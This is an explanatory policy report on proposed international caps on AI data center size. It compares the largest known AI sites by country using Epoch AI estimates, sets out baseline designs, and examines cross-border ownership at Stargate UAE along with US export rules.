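# Which Countries Have the Largest AI Sites, and Who Would Accept a Cap Based on Them

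## What a cap on AI facility size is, and what its baseline decides

A cap on AI facility size is a proposed treaty rule that would limit how large any single AI data center may be. The idea is under discussion but is not law anywhere, and as of late November 2026 no government appears to have formally proposed it. It is one of a group of plans to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems by controlling the computing hardware they depend on. Most of the largest sites are in the United States, so the size limit and the date used for counting existing sites would affect countries very unequally.

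### What a very large site contains

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run specialised AI hardware. "AI site" means the same here, and a "campus" is a site with several buildings. The buildings hold AI chips, which are either graphics processors such as Nvidia's or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. They also hold power supplies, cooling machinery and the network equipment that links the chips. Companies use these sites to run experiments, train new models and serve finished models to customers.

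Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. That works well enough for a database but would cause problems in a treaty, because two halls that were each under the cap but together over it would break the limit if they were 9 km apart and comply if they were 11 km apart.

There are two common ways to state a site's size. One is IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware, in megawatts (MW). It leaves out cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 percent by Epoch AI's estimate, so a treaty that said only "500 megawatts" would leave it unclear whether overheads counted. Average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The largest known site, in Memphis, Tennessee, had 1,246 MW of IT power at the end of November 2026, by Epoch AI's count.

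The other measure counts computing capacity instead of electricity. A site's size in H100-equivalents (H100e) is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100e as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 MW, so 1,000 MW corresponds to roughly a million H100e. Newer chips change that ratio, and two of the largest American sites already swap places in Epoch AI's ranking when the unit changes from megawatts to H100e.

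### Why size matters, and why some people want to limit it

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers through a vast amount of arithmetic. Researchers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total for a training run is the speed of the hardware multiplied by the time it runs. More arithmetic has tended to produce more capable models. Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote in 2025 that capabilities were continuing to grow predictably with the computing and energy used in training. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, gives a doubling every six months over the past decade, which is the same rate.

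A facility cap would make a very large run slow, and occupy a whole site for months, without forbidding the run. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, working at half their theoretical speed in a fast 8-bit format, need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. As a rough calculation on the same assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations would take about four months at a site of 100,000 H100e and less than two weeks at a site of a million. This optimistically assumes that the work divides as efficiently among a million chips as among sixteen.

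Scher and colleagues want to slow such runs because they fear the runs could produce artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that developers are not on track to make such a system safe before they build it. They also give misuse, mass unemployment and military instability as reasons for a halt. They would rather restrict systems based on their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computing as a proxy.

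That argument supports limits on computing in general. Limiting sites has the particular advantage that other governments can see them. *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that large clusters of hardware are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and Scher and colleagues think a site above 100,000 H100e is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw. Checking what the chips inside are computing is much harder. They say inspectors would need continuing physical access to do this with present technology. A cap in megawatts would be easier for inspectors to check, since much of the evidence is visible from outside.

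There are good objections, some from people who share the fear. Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, a group that wants superintelligence prohibited. Their *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States because it does not directly address the risk and leaves room to build dangerous systems. The same reasoning applies to a facility cap, since a developer could train for longer or try to spread one run across several permitted sites.

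Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a site at the cap could, after two years, train a model that would once have required a site nine times as large. Their draft restricts AI research for this reason. Without such a restriction, a fixed cap on facility size would delay more capable models for some time, depending on how quickly the treaty's members agreed to lower the cap.

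The cap would also limit sites that aren't training new models. A site that only answers customers' questions with last year's model can use as many megawatts as one training its successor, and the cap would treat the two alike.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

A national total limits how much computing a country has, but not how the country divides it among sites. A country could put its whole allowance into one enormous site, whereas under a facility cap it could build fifty medium ones. The American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 used national totals. It sorted countries into tiers and, as Harithas (2025) describes it, strictly capped the middle tier's access to advanced chips to keep those countries at least a generation behind. Washington has since rescinded the rule, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes.

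A limit on a single training run restricts the total computation used to train one model, wherever the chips are. Most treaty drafts so far take this approach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed that states agree not to develop AI systems beyond a set amount of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten list numerical thresholds for four proposals, all of which prohibit runs above some number of FLOP.

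Two of those four also limit processing speed to a fixed number of operations per second. This makes them similar to a facility cap, because a site's size in H100e is itself a processing speed. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, applies his limit to the speed at which a model runs, which he treats as roughly the speed of the cluster running it. He also suggests enforcing the limit through hardware that accepts only a limited set of approved connections. A rule of that type depends on how chips are connected, regardless of which building they are in.

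The best-developed draft, by Scher and colleagues, conflicts with a facility cap in one respect. It would let large data centers stay where they are, in private hands and under inspection, and would require states to gather scattered chips into few enough places for inspectors to cover. A facility cap pushes owners to spread chips over more sites, so anyone who wants both a cap and close inspection has to accept more sites to inspect.

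### The baseline and three ways to use it

The baseline is the set of sites existing on a chosen date, which a treaty uses to set its cap and measure each state's position. In an invented example, Northland has one 1,000 MW site and five 200 MW sites on the baseline date, for a total of 2,000 MW. Southland has two 200 MW sites, for a total of 400 MW. Negotiators are considering a cap of 500 MW.

| Design | Largest site open to Northland | Largest site open to Southland | Limit on national totals |
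|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ceiling at 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW | None |
| National freeze | 2,000 MW, if it merged all its sites | 400 MW, if it merged both its sites | 2,000 MW and 400 MW |
| Existing-site exemption, cap of 500 MW | 1,000 MW, the site it already has | 500 MW | None |

A uniform ceiling is one maximum size for every site in every country. Northland has to halve its biggest site, and it loses its lead in site size as soon as Southland builds up to the ceiling. Northland keeps its fivefold lead in total capacity for as long as it can keep outbuilding Southland. If the negotiators set the ceiling at 1,000 MW instead, Northland at first gives up only the right to build larger sites, and Southland may still catch up.

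A national freeze holds each country to the capacity it had on the baseline date, which makes the five-to-one ratio permanent. A freeze limits a country's total capacity but not the size of its individual sites, so strictly speaking it is not a facility cap. It belongs in the comparison because "a cap at today's level" could mean either a freeze or a uniform ceiling at today's maximum, and Southland's prospects under the two are nearly opposite.

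An existing-site exemption lets sites already above the cap stay but forbids new ones of that size. Northland keeps the only 1,000 MW site in the world, and Southland could never match it, even though Southland might one day overtake Northland in total capacity. Much would depend on whether Northland may replace the site's chips. If the treaty measures sites in megawatts, each new generation of chips would give Northland more computing at the same power, within the rules. If it measures them in H100e, Northland would have to leave part of the site empty as it installed better chips.

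The baseline date matters as much as the design. Suppose Southland had a second 1,000 MW site for the region half built on that date. If the baseline counts only running hardware, the exemption would not cover the site, and a freeze would keep it from operating. If the baseline also counts sites under construction, Southland would have a giant site of its own and a total of 1,400 MW, compared with Northland's 2,000 MW.

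Arms control has used both of the first two kinds of rule. Among the precedents Scher and colleagues collect, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited every American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, and the SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warship displacement so tightly that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships. Its parties first exchanged inventories of what they had, which is a baseline in the sense used here. These cases show that states can agree to numerical limits, even painful ones, but as the draft's commentary concedes, they are not evidence that a limit on AI would achieve its purpose.

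### Whose site it is

Northland and Southland each owned everything on their own soil. Ownership of real sites is often more complicated, so a treaty would need terms to distinguish the parties involved. The host state is the state on whose territory a site stands. The owner's state is the home state of the company that owns the chips, which may not be the company that owns the land and buildings. The operator runs the site, and the user is the company whose models train or run there.

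A 400 MW site in Southland might hold chips owned by a Northland company and be rented to a developer from a third country. Under a uniform ceiling of 500 MW, the site is lawful whichever country it counts toward. Under a freeze, somebody has to decide whose allowance it uses, and if it counts toward Southland's, it uses all 400 MW.

American policy in November 2026 was already turning to more than one of these criteria. Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* reports that new export controls require data centers anywhere in the world to hold a US licence before they provide large volumes of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Whether that rule applies depends on who uses the data center. In the same week, President Trump threatened, but did not impose, a tax on American companies that build data centers abroad, which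 would be based on ownership.

### Where governments stand

The closest thing to official negotiation is the dialogue between the United States and China, which has not publicly included a limit on sites. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House passage and a Chinese one, and neither mentions a cap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined an agenda on 10 November that covered testing practices, human judgment and incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but no written statement recorded it,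 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The mood in Washington is against any limits. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even the executive whose call to pace frontier development set off September's debate conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Individual legislators have gone further than their governments. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though neither measure is a treaty limit on the size of a site. Some government may have proposed such a limit in private, which the public record would not show.

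There is no official text to interpret, so the argument has to start from the sites. The first questions are which countries have sites above a given size, and whether the answer changes with the unit or date used. The next are whether a country that leads today would keep its lead under the cap, which governments would have reason to sign, and which government would be responsible for a site in one country that a company from another country owns.

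## Which countries have the largest AI sites

The five largest AI sites known to be operating are all in the United States. The largest known site in China has less than a fifth of the IT power of the largest American site, and a site in Malaysia appears to be about twice as large as the Chinese one. Nearly all of these figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates the capacity of most sites from the outside because owners seldom publish exact numbers.

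### Sites operating in late 2026

| Country | Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | Chip owner | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | 30 Nov 2026 |
| United States | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | 30 Nov 2026 |
| United States | OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | 30 Nov 2026 |
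| United States | Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | 30 Nov 2026 |
| United States | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | 30 Nov 2026 |
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | 473 (240 well supported) | 584,000 (282,000 well supported) | Unknown | 2 Oct 2026 |
| China | VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 | 123,000 | ByteDance (speculative) | 30 Oct 2026 |
| China | Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | Huawei | 6 Nov 2026 |
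| China | Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 169 | 32,000 | Alibaba | 14 Jul 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Google Waltham Cross | 88 | 124,000 | Google | 4 Sep 2026 |
| Indonesia | Oracle Batam | 72 | 84,000 | Oracle (likely) | 4 Sep 2026 |
| Norway | CoreWeave Norway | 42 | 51,000 | CoreWeave | 4 Sep 2026 |
| Australia | Southgate Melbourne | 41 | 46,000 | Firmus | 4 Sep 2026 |

The last four rows come from Globaia (2026), a third-party copy of Epoch AI's data, and those sites may not be the largest in their countries. The table has no row for the Gulf states, India, Japan or South Korea, whose largest operating sites remain unclear. It is good evidence about the top of the list, but it can't reliably show which country comes fourth or fifth.

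The Malaysian figure depends partly on an estimated completion date. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) gives 473 MW for ten buildings in Johor Bahru, near Singapore. Six buildings, with 240 MW, looked complete in January 2026, and at the end of that month the developer, DayOne, reported 390 MW in service across all its Johor sites. The other four were still under construction in April. Epoch AI counts them as running from 2 October because it allowed three months to finish the work and three more to reach full capacity. If those four are late, Nusajaya has 240 MW, barely more than China's largest site.

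Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes that larger Chinese site, where the data-center company VNET has four buildings running. Epoch AI thinks they contain Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The two smaller Chinese sites in the table have almost equal power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists three working buildings at Huawei's own campus, and Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) lists six at Alibaba's, filled with Nvidia's H20 chips, which are much slower than the H100. Together the three Chinese sites have 560 MW, less than Fairwater Atlanta alone. They have 236,000 H100e, less than a third of Atlanta's, because their chips do less computing per megawatt. For the same reason, Google's 88 MW site in Britain roughly matches Ulanqab in H100e.

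A site with as much power as Ulanqab is unremarkable in the United States. Counting the top five and the American sites in Globaia's copy together, at least eleven have more than Ulanqab's 221 MW in operation, although four of those exceed it by less than 20 MW. Epoch AI covers American sites across the country, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

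### Why the largest site changed in November

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By 30 November, Colossus 2 had risen to 1,246 MW, while the figures for New Carlisle and Abilene were unchanged.

Epoch AI's summary does not explain the extra 300 MW. New hardware most likely came into service, since Epoch AI already expected Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in 2027, but a better count of equipment already running would also have raised the figure. A treaty baseline of 6 November would exclude new hardware. If Epoch AI had undercounted, however, the site was already above 1,200 MW on that date, and the negotiators would have recorded too low a figure.

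The record for power at a single site rose by 20 percent between the two November dates, a large change even for this industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that this record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a pace at which a 20 percent rise would take more than two and a half months. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to the same source. The change also widened the gap with China. Epoch AI put Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's on 6 November, and the figures in the table now put it at 5.5 percent.

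### How Epoch AI estimates a site's size

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts first find a site, using company announcements, news reports, other databases and satellite images. A data center looks much like a warehouse from above, so they check for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which a warehouse would not have together.

The cooling units then provide an estimate of power. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the owner has to install enough cooling to remove it. Analysts count the units and their fans, and estimate what each unit can remove from its type and dimensions, using a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

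IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the calculated cooling capacity of seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

Sometimes Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, and of what type. It can then use a second formula, which it considers more trustworthy:

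IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Permits and company statements provide further checks. For Abilene, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of total power per building, based on six sources with figures from 139 to 190 MW.

Converting megawatts to H100e usually requires another guess. If the chips are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner is thought to have bought about three months before the building opened. It adds up their peak speed in an 8-bit number format and divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half that. The two definitions differ only for chips whose 8-bit speed isn't twice their 16-bit speed, so a treaty would have to choose one.

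The hardest judgement is often whether a finished building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images, for water vapour above the cooling towers and for cars parked outside. At Zhangbei in December 2025, some cooling units had snow in their fan openings. Warm air would have melted it, so Epoch AI concluded that those units were off.

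### How wrong the estimates could be

Epoch AI calculates that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. That gives a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. If the errors are independent and lognormally distributed, there is about a 70 percent chance that Colossus 2 is the larger of the two, which is too uncertain for a rule that depends on which site is largest.

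The American sites' lead over the known Chinese ones is much more certain. Epoch AI would have to have overestimated Colossus 2 and underestimated Ulanqab, each by a factor of about 2.4, for the two to be equal in power. Even the range for Fairwater Atlanta, fifth on the list, starts at around 450 MW, which is above the top of Ulanqab's range, around 310 MW.

It is unclear how much to trust the factor of 1.4. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it learned the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. In others it compared the model's estimate with another, such as one based on chip numbers, and the model's was between 77 and 118 percent of the other. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those comparisons,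 so they are not an independent test.

The cooling formula also gives a wrong estimate if the cooling equipment is misidentified. Epoch AI once mistook less powerful cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and estimated 1,500 MW for a building far too small for that much power. That error was large enough to notice, but a smaller one of the same kind might be missed.

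In the September data that Globaia copied, the Horinger campus had four operating buildings and 242 MW. By 6 November Epoch AI had cut that to three buildings and 170 MW. It removed one building of about 55 MW, which it had counted as running since February and now expects to open in December, and lowered its estimate for the other three from about 187 MW to 170. Epoch AI also scales Horinger's capacity down to the reported share of server racks in use in the area, about 76 percent. If that adjustment applies evenly to all three buildings, they could support about 224 MW with every rack full, as much as Ulanqab. A cap on capacity would presumably use the higher figure.

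The 221 MW estimate for Ulanqab may have a similar weakness. Epoch AI assumes that each building there began operating three months after its structure was finished, as it did at Horinger before it looked for moving fans. The latest high-resolution image on its page is from May 2026. The estimate could be too high if the servers arrived late, or too low if another building has opened since.

H100e figures are less certain than the megawatts they are based on, because they can be wrong about the chips as well as the power. This matters most for the sites in China and Malaysia, where Epoch AI had to estimate which type of chips are used and sometimes doesn't know who owns them.

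### Sites under construction

The figures below show each site's planned capacity at completion, including what is already running. New Carlisle's 1,925 MW, for example, includes the 1,037 MW in the first table.

| Country | Site | IT power at completion (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | Q2 2028 |
| United States | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
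| United States | OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| United States | Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 |
| United States | Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1,000 (announced) | Unclear |
| China | VNET Ulanqab | 700 | Q3 2027 to early 2028 |
| China | Huawei Horinger | 351 | Q1 2028 |
| Norway | Microsoft Narvik | 92 | End of 2026 |

The five American projects are the largest planned sites that Epoch AI tracks. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. Its 1,000 MW figure comes from the developers and may include cooling, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

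If these plans go ahead, the largest American site in 2028 will still have about three times the power of the largest known Chinese one, though the Chinese site would rank fourth in the world today. Chinese companies may be planning much more. VNET describes Ulanqab as part of a programme to build three clusters of around a gigawatt or more by 2036, and Epoch AI mentions an unconfirmed report that Horinger could grow to 50 buildings.

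Narvik has a small power capacity, but Globaia's copy lists the site at 265,000 H100e at completion, more than the three Chinese sites now have combined. It is due to use 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. None of its buildings appeared to be running in July.

The list of future sites is less reliable than the first table. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so the list covers only the next two or three years. Schedules also slip, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025. Permits are among the best evidence about future buildings. Many American local governments publish them online, but Epoch AI says that their availability varies greatly across the world. The list of future sites therefore probably favours the United States more than the list of operating sites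 does, because finished buildings are visible in satellite images.

### What the data may leave out

Epoch AI covered 86 sites on 16 September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. On 6 November, it estimated the share of world capacity it covered at 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales. By 30 November it covered 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

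Much of the missing capacity is probably in older and smaller buildings, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW when complete. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Epoch AI has missed half of the very large sites. Large sites also attract news coverage and are easier to see, although some are harder to spot. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can contain tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

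Epoch AI uses a lower inclusion threshold for sites outside the United States because it wants more balanced global coverage. This does not affect the ranking of the largest sites, but a count of sites per country would understate the United States' lead.

A missing site would matter most for a treaty if it were in China. Epoch AI estimates its coverage at 45 percent overall but doesn't break that down by country, so its coverage of China could be considerably lower. Its pages mention other Chinese campuses, including one of Huawei's in Wuhu and comparable data centers in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's separate database of chip clusters, *GPU clusters*, anonymizes the Chinese systems and rounds their specifications, so outsiders can't use it to look for a particular site.

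A Chinese site somewhat larger than Ulanqab could easily be missing from the table. One as large as Colossus 2 is much less likely to be missing, because it would need more than five times Ulanqab's power and correspondingly more cooling and electrical equipment. A government could still try to disguise such a site, and Epoch AI's method is not designed to detect disguised sites.

### Site size compared with national shares of computing

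The United States has the five largest known AI sites. The most widely repeated estimate of its share of the world's AI computing, from Epoch AI in May 2025, is about three-quarters. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI for shares of about 70 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, and RAND, an American research institute, for a US lead of up to tenfold in high-performance clusters. *Compute Power by Geography* (Visuals for Humans, undated), a tally of 482 clusters in Epoch AI's data, gives shares of 77.6 percent and 10.8 percent, but it is a weaker source because it leaves out clusters without a confirmed location or performance figure.

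Epoch AI itself doesn't seem to have published anything newer. All these shares describe the clusters Epoch AI has found, not every AI chip in each country. Epoch AI believes the overall distribution is broadly representative but warns that future shares could change dramatically. Three-quarters is a reasonable rough figure for 2025, but it isn't a measurement for November 2026.

By the 70 and 15 percent estimates, the United States has about five times as much AI computing as China. The gap between single sites is wider, since Colossus 2 has twelve times the H100e of Ulanqab. This may be partly because China spreads its chips over more sites and partly because Epoch AI has not found the largest Chinese ones.

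Most computing in both countries is outside the very largest sites. In Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data, the tracked sites had 13.9 million H100e in early September. If that was 44 percent of the world total, the total was about 32 million. The five largest American sites, with 4.9 million at the end of November, would then have around 15 percent of the world's computing. Because the 44 percent estimate is uncertain, their share could be anywhere from 10 to 27 percent.

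The same arithmetic gives China 15 percent of 32 million, or 4.8 million H100e, and the three sites in the table have a twentieth of that. Figures released at a Chinese industry conference suggest a much smaller national total. Tao reports 788 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025 (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second) and a forecast of 1,037 by the end of that year from IDC, a market research firm. The forecast converts to about a million H100e, of which the three sites would have nearly a quarter. The two totals differ in date and probably in what they count. By either total, at least three-quarters of China's AI computing is outside these three sites.

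Malaysia is the clearest example of how the two rankings can differ. One large campus puts it second by size of largest known site, ahead of China. But in the Visuals for Humans tally, all countries other than the United States and China have only about 12 percent of computing between them. The owner of the chips at the Malaysian campus is unknown.

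## Sites whose host, owner and user are in different countries

Stargate UAE, the 1,000 MW cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, is the largest project whose host, owner and user are not all from one country. An Emirati company probably owns the chips, although people often describe the Gulf's AI sites as foreign-owned. The user is American, and the US government decides whether the chips may be shipped.

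### Who does what at Stargate UAE

| Role | Who holds it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Certain |
| Buildings | Khazna Data Centers (probably) | Inference from Khazna's statements |
| Chips | G42 (likely), possibly Oracle | Inference from reported export agreements |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | The partners' announcement of May 2025 |
| Use | OpenAI | Project announcements and outside estimates |
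| Finance | Unclear | Only total costs are public |
| Export permission | US Commerce Department | Published regulation |

G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the probable owner of the chips is very close to the host government. G42 also has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

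The evidence that G42 owns the chips is thin. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* calls G42's ownership likely, and cites reported export agreements suggesting that G42 "and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene in Texas. If the partners repeated that arrangement in Abu Dhabi, the chips would be American-owned and the common description would be right. The contracts between G42, Oracle and OpenAI would show who owns the chips, but the companies don't appear to have published them.

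The buildings are more clearly Emirati. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive of the data-center company Khazna refers to "our site" and expects to hand over capacity to customers this year. Khazna therefore seems to be a landlord preparing halls for other companies' chips. The building contractor, ALEC, is a subsidiary of the Investment Corporation of Dubai.

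OpenAI is the user in the sense that its models will run there, but many of the people who use those models may be Emirati. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, according to Reuters. It is unclear how much of the capacity would go to training models rather than running them.

Officials and journalists often confuse the cost of the cluster with that of the planned 5,000 MW campus around it. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives $30 billion as the cost of the whole campus, while Reuters gives it as the cost of the first 1,000 MW. Reuters is probably right, since Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion for the cluster alone. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data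 centers in the United States. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI, so Emirati investors have a stake of unknown size in the site's main user.

### Progress on the site, and the effect of the war

When Epoch AI updated its Stargate UAE entry on 18 November 2026, it still listed no operating capacity. It estimated that the first two buildings would reach 200 MW and 253,000 H100e on 1 December, and that the cluster would reach 1,000 MW and about two million H100e in January 2028.

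Those dates are based on old evidence. The latest satellite image in the entry is from November 2025 and shows two partly built halls, with no clear sign of any others. Epoch AI estimated the December date by comparing the halls with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was three to six months further along, though the builders in Abu Dhabi were working faster. The 2028 date assumes that construction of eight more 100 MW buildings started over the following months, which an image from 2025 could not show.

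Later reports give much stronger evidence for the first 200 MW than for the rest. In February 2026, Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reported that the structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way. In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first advanced chips had arrived in the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August, Khazna had enclosed both buildings and was installing equipment. But in late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and no public source seems to confirm that it is running.

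Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts US troops, has become a possible military target. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). In April an Iranian military video mentioned the Stargate site by name.

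Khazna says the war caused no delays in delivery, and G42 says work is progressing as planned, though both companies have customers to reassure. Reuters' sources, all anonymous, agree that the first phase will continue, with some extra protection against air attack. They expect the rest of the campus to become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan.

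A 5,000 MW campus on 26 square kilometres is one site by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, but this redesign would split the same capacity into several sites across the UAE. A facility cap that forbade the campus might permit all of them. The UAE would then have made much the same change that a cap would force on it, but for military reasons. It would also face the same drawbacks. The National points out that each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, and that large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

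### Permission from Washington

The United States controls the supply of chips to Stargate UAE, though it doesn't host the site and may not own any of the chips. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the exceptions in a July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Emirati government agencies may receive the chips without a licence, as may eight American companies (including OpenAI and Oracle) and their subsidiaries. G42 and its cloud division, Core42, may too, but their permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

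The exemption applies only if the recipient and all the end users are on the approved list. Chips that G42 owns and OpenAI uses would qualify. If G42 rented the same chips to a company not on the list, the exemption would depend on whether a renter counts as an end user.

If G42 and Core42 haven't become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline, they must apply to BIS to keep their status. The rule doesn't define "U.S. companies", and export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and didn't know how seriously to take it. The phrase could mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 has held exploratory talks about a majority sale. June Park, a political economist whom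 EnterpriseAM interviewed, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep the present status than to restructure.

If G42 became an American company, the country of Stargate UAE's owner would change from the UAE to the United States, even though no chips had moved. In the meantime, the UAE would still need American permission if it switched suppliers, because chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals as Nvidia's.

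American conditions can also apply to a chip after its sale. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) describes the terms BIS introduced in January for chips going to China and Macau. The exporter has to confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely or after the sale. The buyer has to vet its own customers, so a Chinese cloud company that rents out the chips takes on a duty to the American government.

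### The November rule on rented computing

The United States restricted who may own advanced chips before it clearly restricted who may rent them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever that company is. But such a company could apparently still rent time on the same chips in someone else's data center. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers.

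On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to close this route. It took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises the rule's central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

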